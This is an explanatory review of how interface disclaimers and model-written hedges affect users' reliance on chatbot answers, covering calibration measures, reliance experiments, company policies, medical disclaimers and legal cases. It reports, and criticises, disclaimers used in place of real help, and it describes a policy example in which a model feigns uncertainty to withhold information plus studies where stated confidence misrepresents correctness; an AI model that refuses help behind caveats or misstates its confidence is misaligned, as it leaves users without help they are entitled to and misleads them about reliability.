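# Added Disclaimers and Model-Expressed Uncertainty: How Each Affects Reliance on AI Answers

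## Two kinds of caution and how their effects are measured

Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that generate text from patterns in their training data) answer most questions in fluent, confident prose, and some of those answers are wrong. OpenAI tells users on its help pages that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, and asks them to verify important information elsewhere. Developers can show such a caution in the interface around the answer, or get the model to write it into the answer. Researchers have tested both, mostly by measuring whether people who see a caution follow wrong advice less often.

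*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this question about a rare fact as an example: which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*? A chatbot might reply "KVOS", give the same reply above a small line reading "AI can make mistakes", or reply "I'm not sure, but I think it was KVOS".

A user who sees either the disclaimer or the hedge learns that the answer "KVOS" may be wrong. The disclaimer is on the screen before the user types anything and stays there when the next question is the capital of France, so it gives no reason to doubt "KVOS" more than "Paris." The hedge "I'm not sure, but" can give such a reason if the model produces it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If every reply opens with the hedge, it carries no more information than the disclaimer.

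A *standing caveat* is a caution that appears with every answer, or every answer on a topic, however likely it is to be wrong. A *hedge* is wording that lowers the certainty of a particular statement. A *targeted hedge* appears only on answers that a signal marks as more likely to be wrong.

### Who writes the caution, and what it depends on

A caution can come from the model or from the *wrapper*, meaning everything around the model that shapes what the user sees: interface text, output filters, rewriting steps, and the system prompt, in which a company gives the model its standing instructions. A caution can also either stay constant or vary with the chance that the answer is wrong. Either source can produce either type, so there are four combinations.

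| | Constant | Varies with the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrapper** | A fixed notice under the text box | A confidence label that software sets for each answer |
| **Model** | A caveat that the model has learned to recite in every reply | A hedge that follows the model's own confidence |

Fixed notices are the familiar kind of caution. *Hugging Chat*, an entry in Microsoft's library of design examples, shows the chatbot's interface in February 2024 with the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false."

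Wrappers can also produce cautions that vary from answer to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a step after the model that fits the hedges in an answer to a separate confidence signal. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues designed interfaces that show "high" or "low" confidence, or a figure such as 85% or 30%, beside each reply. Whether such a label tracks the chance of error depends entirely on the signal behind it.

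System prompts can create a borderline case. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* describes instructions from July 2024 that let some of Anthropic's Claude models tell users they might be hallucinating (producing plausible but false statements) on very obscure subjects. Anthropic wrote the rule, but the model generates the warning. Among obscure subjects, the warning is a standing caveat because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. If models err more often on obscure subjects than on common ones, though, the warning is some evidence of error when answers on all subjects are compared.

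Developers have to train a model to hedge in line with its own confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built a set of answers whose hedges matched the model's confidence, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on them so that it would write such hedges unaided. Anthropic sets a similar goal in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, that the model should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Stating this goal is not evidence of how well Claude meets it.

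A model can also produce a constant caveat itself. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of replies that all end "As an AI, I may be wrong about this", the model will produce that sentence without a filter or system prompt, after Paris as readily as after KVOS. Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) cites an observation that models tend to give a default hedged answer to unfamiliar questions, in a form that depends on how the training data handled unfamiliar examples. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn the style of honest hedging from a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question names something rare. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), models' use of strengthening and weakening words ranges from perfect to anti-correlated with correctness, in which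 case a hedged answer is more likely to be right than a plain one.

People often contrast a canned disclaimer with "genuine" uncertainty. The word "genuine" is useful if it means only that the wording would have been different had the model's confidence been different, whether or not the model experiences doubt. *Model confidence* is how certain the model is of an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each next piece of text, from repeated answers to the same question, or from the model's response to a separate question. Eikema and colleagues use repeated answers and measure confidence in a statement as the rate at which fresh answers do not contradict it. In that sense, as Yona and colleagues put it, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if the user asked again.

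*Faithful calibration* is agreement between the certainty of the wording and this confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the score for a reply of L sentences as

F = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

where decisiveness is how certain each sentence sounds to a reader, and both quantities run from 0 to 1. A single sentence that sounds 0.9 certain when the model's confidence is 0.5 scores 0.6. The facts do not enter into it. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and states it flatly, is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues class such errors as "honest mistakes", which better hedging cannot remove.

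### How well a caution tracks error

Comparison with the facts requires other measures. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When calibration is good, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct.

*Expected calibration error* measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

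The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers, so lower is better. For an answer given 90%, the squared difference is 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. Better calibration lowers the score, and so does a wider gap between the probabilities given to right and wrong answers.

That separation matters because calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability of a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance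 that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1. A constant signal ties every pair and gives 0.5, the same as chance.

Hedges that models write unprompted can be little better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of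 their right ones, so in about seven of every ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both were hedged or neither was. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged some hedging.

Signals that researchers extract from models in other ways do better. Yona and colleagues found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, but the scores for correct and incorrect answers still overlap considerably. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, reducing errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. They prefer plotting that whole trade-off to reporting either calibration error or AUROC alone.

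### What users do with it

These numbers are all calculated without observing users. A well-targeted hedge has no effect if nobody reads it. Users may also change their behaviour in response to a standing caveat, even though it carries no information about the specific answer.

*Over-reliance* is following AI advice that is wrong, such as accepting the answer KVOS when it was a different station. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice that would have helped, such as sticking with a worse guess when KVOS was right. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it helps and rejecting it when it does not, so measuring it requires both cases where the advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

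In the usual experiment, the participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this sequence in 20 of them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes a typical version, in which 400 participants solved logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants gave an answer and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some saw the advice unmodified, and others saw it with one of three modifications, one of which was the same disclaimer on every piece of advice. Participants then answered and rated their certainty again. Correct answers earned a bonus in both rounds.

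In this design, participants give a first answer before they see the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues argue that people who see the advice along with the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can inflate over-reliance. The first answer also helps researchers tell what the advice changed, because a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI may have thought the same all along. Bo and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the first answer already matched the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers can also use the person's own prediction to work out how well an ideal combination of person and AI would have done, and compare the actual result with that.

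When one party is right and the other wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Participant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of helpful advice that participants followed, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of harmful advice that they rejected. Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following harmful advice, and treat a ratio above 1 as appropriate reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines two cruder measures that ignore correctness. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction*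 is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moved to the AI's answer.

A hypothetical example shows why both rates must be measured. Suppose participants disagree with the advice 200 times. In 100 of those cases the advice is right and they are wrong, and in the other 100 the reverse is true. Without a caution, they switch to right advice 60 times and to wrong advice 40 times. With a caution, those numbers fall to 45 and 30. Over-reliance is down by a quarter, so the caution would look like a success if nothing else were measured. But helpful switches are also down by a quarter, and the ratio of helpful to harmful switches is still 1.5. Participants have become warier of all advice but no better at telling good from bad, and their correct answers fall from 120 to 115.

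Studies also define over-reliance differently. Ten of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed count any acceptance of wrong advice, even if the participant already held the same wrong answer. Another ten count only cases where the participant first disagreed with the advice. Over-reliance figures from two studies may therefore describe different things. Twenty of the studies also used novices, and people often consult a chatbot because they have no first answer.

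Reliance is an effect on a decision, while trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. Someone can rate a system poorly and still use its answer because they have nothing better. Checking is an act, such as opening a source or running a search. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish attempted from successful checking, since a user may look up KVOS and land on a page with the same mistake. A user may also doubt the answer and use it anyway, or reject it without looking anything up. Nearly every study in their review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so claims that a warning "made users sceptical" are often inferred from users' final choices.

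The measures don't always change together. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded agreement with the AI, outside checking and users' confidence in their own answers, and one of its uncertainty displays reduced checking without raising agreement. One possible explanation comes from an interview by Warren and colleagues, in which a participant took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified the answer and saw no need to check it again.

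## Where added caveats come from and why companies use them

A user tells a chatbot that standing up quickly makes them dizzy, and asks what is wrong. This example comes from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). A caution can enter the reply at five points between the model and the user's screen. Cautions added at different points carry different information about the answer, and users can identify the origin of some more easily than others.

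### From the model to the screen

Training is the earliest stage at which caveats can be introduced. Developers fine-tune models on example replies and on people's ratings of replies, and if these favour answers that recommend a doctor, the model will tend to recommend one. While generating a reply, the model has access to the question, the text so far and some internal signal of its own confidence. The caution it learned in training could therefore vary with the chance of error, or it could equally be a habit triggered by a word such as "dizzy", regardless of that chance.

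Companies can also add caveats through the system prompt. They write it before the user has asked anything, so it can only describe kinds of cases, such as "on medical questions, recommend a doctor". The resulting caution appears in the model's usual voice, and users normally can't see the instruction behind it. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to keep the wording of such instructions private by default.

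An instruction can even make a model express doubt. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells its chatbot to hide which model it runs on, and OpenAI marks "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as an acceptable reply. When a higher-ranking rule protected information, OpenAI's models were supposed to answer as if they did not know it. A user cannot judge the model's confidence from "I'm not sure" in such a reply.

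After the model writes an answer, a separate program called a topic classifier can add stock text to it, based on the subject of the question or answer. The classifier can detect that the dizziness question is medical, and perhaps that it is urgent, but not whether the answer names the right cause. If the stock text appears inside the reply and uses the first person, the user cannot tell it from the model's own writing.

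A rewriting step receives the finished answer and can also receive a separate estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. It could then change "this is" to "this may be" only where the estimated chance of error is high. The user sees only the final wording.

The interface footer, the last of the five cautions, uses no information about the answer or its topic. OpenAI described ChatGPT's general disclaimer as "independent of model responses". Its position outside the reply makes clear that it comes from the company. The other four cautions can all reach the user in the same voice, although some could carry information about the answer and others carry none.

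### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 Spec contained rules for both standing caveats and targeted hedges. The standing caveat applied to sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On these subjects, models were to provide information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. They were also to add a short disclaimer, whether or not the answer was likely to be wrong. It could say that the model was not a professional, recommend seeing one, or both.

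In its examples, OpenAI rejects replies that offer disclaimers in place of help. For the dizziness question, the approved reply explains the most common cause (a brief fall in blood pressure on standing), mentions others, and advises seeing a doctor if the symptoms are frequent or severe. The rejected reply is a flat diagnosis. But for a question about buying a stock, OpenAI also rejects a reply that opens "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and then offers only generalities. For a user with suicidal thoughts, it rejects a reply that opens "I am not a therapist".

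OpenAI had a different rule for uncertainty. Models were to express it whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when they were less sure or when a mistake could do more harm. OpenAI ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

Hedging therefore has a cost when the answer is right and a benefit when it is wrong, which implies a threshold. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, c the cost of hedging a right answer and b the benefit of hedging a wrong one. Hedging is worthwhile when

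(1 − p) × b > p × c, or equivalently p < b / (b + c).

OpenAI gives no values for b and c. If b is four times c, the model should hedge whenever p is below 0.8. If the error could injure someone, b is larger and the threshold is higher, so even a fairly confident answer needs a hedge. Hedging every answer makes sense only if p is below the threshold for every answer.

In the Spec, OpenAI also asked models to express uncertainty in everyday language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer requested them. Models were to say "I think" when they had a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and "I'm not sure" when they had no leading guess. OpenAI treated an unnecessary hedge as a small fault. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a kind of digital fingerprint, and in this case a widely published value). OpenAI labels a correct answer that begins "If I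 remember correctly" as having "minor issues".

OpenAI has revised the Spec more than once since then, including on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance reorganised around five values, intended to help models use good judgement where their instructions run out. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the update also drops most of the old style rules. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one and found them "philosophically and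 practically similar", but that judgement is about the whole document, not the disclaimer rules specifically.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats needless caveats as a failure of over-caution. Both companies' policies thus treat a caveat as a drawback unless it helps the user.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

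The best-documented decline in caveats is in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions to 17 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They based the questions on common searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They also gave models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received every item three times.

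The team ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years in its results are the models' release years. For the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell with each new cohort of models.

| Model release year | Models | Average with disclaimer | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4, 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% |
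| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |

The decline in disclaimers is clear, but it looks smooth partly because of averaging. The starting point comes from one OpenAI model, and one Google model accounts for most of the 2024 average. The reported drop of 8.1 percentage points a year comes from a line fitted to only four yearly averages. Still, two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers.

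The image results are less consistent. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. Yet they also report that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammogram answers, 68.8% of X-ray answers and 26.0% of skin answers. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The other three 2025 models had almost stopped adding disclaimers to images.

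Sharma and colleagues counted a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model is not a licensed medical professional and that its answer should not replace professional advice. They searched for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and checked the results by hand. Advice to consult a doctor did not count. By that definition, the reply to the dizziness question that OpenAI approved contains no disclaimer, while "I am not a therapist", which OpenAI rejected, resembles the phrases they searched for. Some of the decline in disclaimers may therefore come from models recommending care instead of stating that they are not professionals, a change the study did not measure.

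The study tested the models through their APIs, the connections that programmers use, so its data would not include a footer shown under the text box of a consumer app. The newest models tested are also well over a year old. The study shows that explicit disclaimers had largely disappeared from model output by early 2025, but users of the apps may still have seen warnings.

The disclaimers that remained depended more on the subject than on any obvious measure of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of mental health answers but only 0.3% of answers on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous. For images, models added disclaimers more often to high-risk cases, such as suspicious mammograms, than to low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo's rate reached 52% for the most suspicious category of mammogram. This is consistent with models responding to how serious a finding looked,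 which is a good reason for caution but is different from how likely they were to misread it.

Across models, however, those that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 across all image types. Someone choosing between models could have taken frequent disclaimers as a weak sign of lower accuracy, but that would not help a user decide which of one model's answers to doubt. Sharma and colleagues leave that question to future work. They also can't determine which design changes caused the decline, because companies do not publish how their safety features work.

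Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, raise the separate problem of where a warning appears. Google has promised that they "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the Guardian found no such disclaimer when users are first shown medical advice. This does not strictly contradict Google's promise, which does not specify where on the page the warning will be. But someone who reads only the first few lines may miss a warning further down.

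### Why companies add caveats and drop them

The argument that caveats protect users rests on the fact that models still make mistakes in a fluent, authoritative tone. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, told Gregory that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and make people think more critically. He added that users may also cause errors by leaving out important context or misreading their own symptoms. This is a good argument for a standing caveat on medical topics, because a model may be justifiably confident in its answer to the question as asked, and a hedge based on that confidence wouldn't account for a symptom the user never mentioned.

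Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings interrupt trust. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless want disclaimers in every medical output, with wording that adapts to the severity of the case and the likelihood of misunderstanding. The disclaimer would then always appear, but its content would vary, more with the stakes than with the chance that the answer is wrong.

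Companies have commercial reasons to remove caveats. *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* reports a suggestion from Pataranutaporn, an outside researcher, that companies competing for users may drop caveats to win trust, because people then worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. Pataranutaporn is inferring the companies' motive, and Sharma and colleagues similarly guess that developers may favour conversational fluency and engagement.

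A more innocent explanation is that more accurate models need fewer warnings, which fits the correlation with diagnostic accuracy as well as the commercial explanation does. OpenAI's examples also suggest that it came to see some disclaimers as a way of avoiding the question. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives from commercial ones, because a more useful product also attracts more use.

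Pataranutaporn also objects that companies "free [themselves] of the obligation to provide the correct advice" when they leave users to judge it. The quotation is about products without warnings, but the objection also applies to disclaimers, because a notice telling users to check important facts leaves them to catch the errors.

### What a disclaimer achieves in law

Liability is the other obvious reason to add a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers give limited protection, and cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 British Columbia tribunal decision. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about claiming a reduced bereavement fare. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and the correct policy was available elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

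The decision suggests that a company will struggle to disown specific information it gives its own customers. It does not settle what a notice beside the chat saying that answers may be wrong would have achieved, because the site had a correct page elsewhere instead of such a notice.

Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*. The radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, having seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. The journalist had soon established that the story was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part or a right to damages.

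The cases involve different kinds of harm. The Air Canada customer believed the chatbot and lost money acting on its answer. The journalist did not believe ChatGPT, and someone else sued. A disclaimer can affect how a reader understands a statement, which is central to defamation. It is less obviously a defence when a customer gets information about a company's services from a chatbot the company invited customers to use for that purpose.

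A warning about errors gives little protection to professionals who use AI. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treated these errors as failures to check rather than excusable faults in a tool. One public database they cite listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026.

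Regulation can require a notice without requiring a warning about accuracy. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act broadly requires companies to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to make AI-generated content identifiable. A label reading "You are chatting with an AI" can meet the first requirement without mentioning mistakes. A user may infer from the label that the answers could be wrong, but that inference applies equally to every answer.

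Regulators have also acted against companies that promise too much. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began Operation AI Comply, a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. In one case, DoNotPay received a $193,000 penalty for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation posting a disclaimer usually also advertises the product, and that advertising a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages users to treat its answers as checked.

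## How a model's own uncertainty reaches its words

A company can write a disclaimer before the model has answered anything. But for a hedge to vary with the chance of error, something inside the model has to differ, while it answers, between answers that are likely to be right and those likely to be wrong. The model or a developer has to turn this internal signal into an estimate of confidence, and the estimate has to affect the choice of words. Each step can lose information, so a model that hedges badly may still contain a good signal.

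### Estimating the model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the model's confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used this method on factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They gave GPT-4o four numbered options and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" to "4".

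GPT-4o's raw probabilities were too extreme, so the team rescaled them. A model computes a score for each option, and a standard formula, the softmax, gives each option a probability in proportion to e raised to its score. Before applying the softmax, the team divided every score by a constant. They chose the constant that gave the lowest expected calibration error on 1,000 separate questions, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. If the four scores are 8, 4, 2 and 0, the first option's probability is 98% before rescaling and 57% after it. Rescaling keeps the options in the same order, so the answer does not change. After rescaling, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.046 and its AUROC was 0.90, which is very good discrimination.

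Token probabilities work best when the possible answers are short and fixed. In free text, a model may divide its probability between "1961" and "August 4, 1961", even though the two answers agree. The probabilities also depend on things unrelated to the facts. Kumaran and colleagues note that moving an option to another place in the list of answers changes both accuracy and confidence. Outsiders often cannot get the probabilities at all. The service that Sadi and colleagues used returned an empty field for them on every call.

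A researcher without access to token probabilities can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and checking how many answers agree with the original. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* uses 20 extra answers. If a model answers "KVOS" to a question about *To Serve and Protect*, and 13 of the extra answers are compatible with KVOS while seven name other stations, its confidence in KVOS is 0.65. A second language model judges which answers contradict each other. On 100 examples, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

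*Semantic entropy* is another measure based on repeated answers. Researchers group the answers that mean the same thing and calculate how widely they spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model names KVOS six times in ten, a second station three times and a third station once. Then H is 0.90. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Semantic entropy describes the question, while agreement describes a particular answer. A reply naming KVOS and a reply naming the third station share the same entropy of 0.90, but the model's agreement with itself is about 0.6 for KVOS and 0.1 for the third station. Agreement is therefore the more direct guide to how strongly a given reply should be hedged.

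Both measures require many extra answers per question and miss any error that the model repeats. If the training data contained a popular mistake, all 20 samples may agree on it. Agreement also favours vague answers, since "a station in Washington State" contradicts fewer alternatives than "KVOS" does.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, but the replies can be useless. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran et al., 2026) tested two versions. In one, each model saw its own answer and chose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the other, it gave a number from 0 to 100. When Google's Gemma 4 31B gave numbers for a set of hard multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of them were 100. Across four models and two sets of questions, AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.53 to 0.65 for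 labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for rescaled token probabilities.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

Researchers may be able to extract a confidence signal that the model does not use. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence by letting them abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When the team repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain, GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor they tested. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

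To test whether confidence causes abstention, the team altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They recorded its activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and on 25 where that preference was slight, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model processed a new question cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The team attributes about two-thirds of the effect to changed confidence and about a quarter to a changed rule for when to abstain.

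This is good evidence that models have an internal signal that controls whether they abstain, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in the facts. The team chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's preference for answering with its preference for abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

Models may also use their confidence inefficiently. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it still answered in the second round was 69.1%, up from 63.7%. That is a small gain for withholding more than half of its answers, given a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.90. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when they all did.

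The wording of instructions also matters. One prompt made GPT-4o abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. But with 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A developer who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that Gemma had no usable measure of its own confidence.

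Stated confidence has a different problem, which is that it can predict whether a model will show an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran then used AUROC to compare how well each measure of confidence predicted this decision and how well it predicted correctness. For confidence labels, AUROC was higher for the decision than for correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26. For rescaled token probabilities, AUROC for the decision was close to or lower than AUROC for correctness in seven of the eight.

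Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence reflected nothing except the chance of being right. If a model withheld every answer below a certain stated confidence, that confidence would predict very well whether the model answered or withheld. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. When one of these models reports 90% confidence, the figure is better evidence that the model will give its answer rather than withhold it than that the answer is right. Kumaran found the same pattern in four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

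### Scoring the match between confidence and wording

The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between how certain each sentence sounds and the model's confidence in it. Suppose an answer about Barack Obama has two sentences. The first says without hedging that he is an American politician. It sounds fully certain and the model's confidence in it is 1, so the gap is 0. The second reads "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". It sounds 0.5 certain and the model's confidence in 1961 is 0.9, so the gap is 0.4. The score is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.80.

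The model would have scored higher if it had stated the year without a hedge. The hedge would have been right if the model's repeated answers had split evenly between 1961 and other years.

| Model's confidence in 1961 | Score with the hedge | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The score penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones. It can stay high even when a long answer contains a serious fault. If nine sentences out of ten match the model's confidence exactly, and the tenth sounds certain when confidence is only 0.2, the answer still scores 0.92.

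Averaging the score over many answers can also hide a failure to hedge. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its average score equals its average confidence. Suppose such a model answers 90 easy questions with confidence 0.95 and 10 hard ones with confidence 0.15. Its average score is 0.87, even though it should have hedged the 10 hard answers.

*Conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG, corrects for this. Researchers sort the answers into ten bands by the model's confidence, average the scores within each band, and then average the bands with equal weight. The ten hard questions now count as much as the 90 easy ones, and the model scores 0.55. A model that never hedges and has answers in every band scores about 0.5, even if most of its questions are easy.

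A model that hedges every answer in the same way, for example with a standing caveat, can score above 0.5 on cMFG, even though researchers usually treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. If every answer sounds 0.5 certain, the average gap across the ten bands is 0.25, so cMFG is 0.75. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to hedge more when it is less confident.

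### Why a faithful hedge can still mislead

Faithfulness scores don't measure whether answers are correct, so a model can hedge faithfully and still mislead. For example, a group of answers might sound 0.95 certain on average when the model's average confidence is 0.7 and only half the answers are right. The wording then overstates accuracy by 0.45. Of this, 0.25 comes from wording that expresses more confidence than the model has, and 0.20 comes from the model's overconfidence. Perfectly faithful hedges would remove the 0.25 but leave the 0.20.

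If a model is underconfident, faithful hedges can make its wording a worse guide to its accuracy. Suppose that on another topic its answers again sound 0.95 certain and its average confidence is 0.6, but 90% of the answers are right. That wording overstates accuracy by 0.05, while wording faithful to the model's confidence would understate it by 0.30. A user who took those hedges literally would reject many correct answers.

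### Choosing the words

Models also have trouble putting a probability into words when they are given the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated output from a forecasting system, with 100 probability estimates for each event. The settings ranged from cancer prediction to restaurant recommendations. The models described each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". The team counted a violation when a model used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one.

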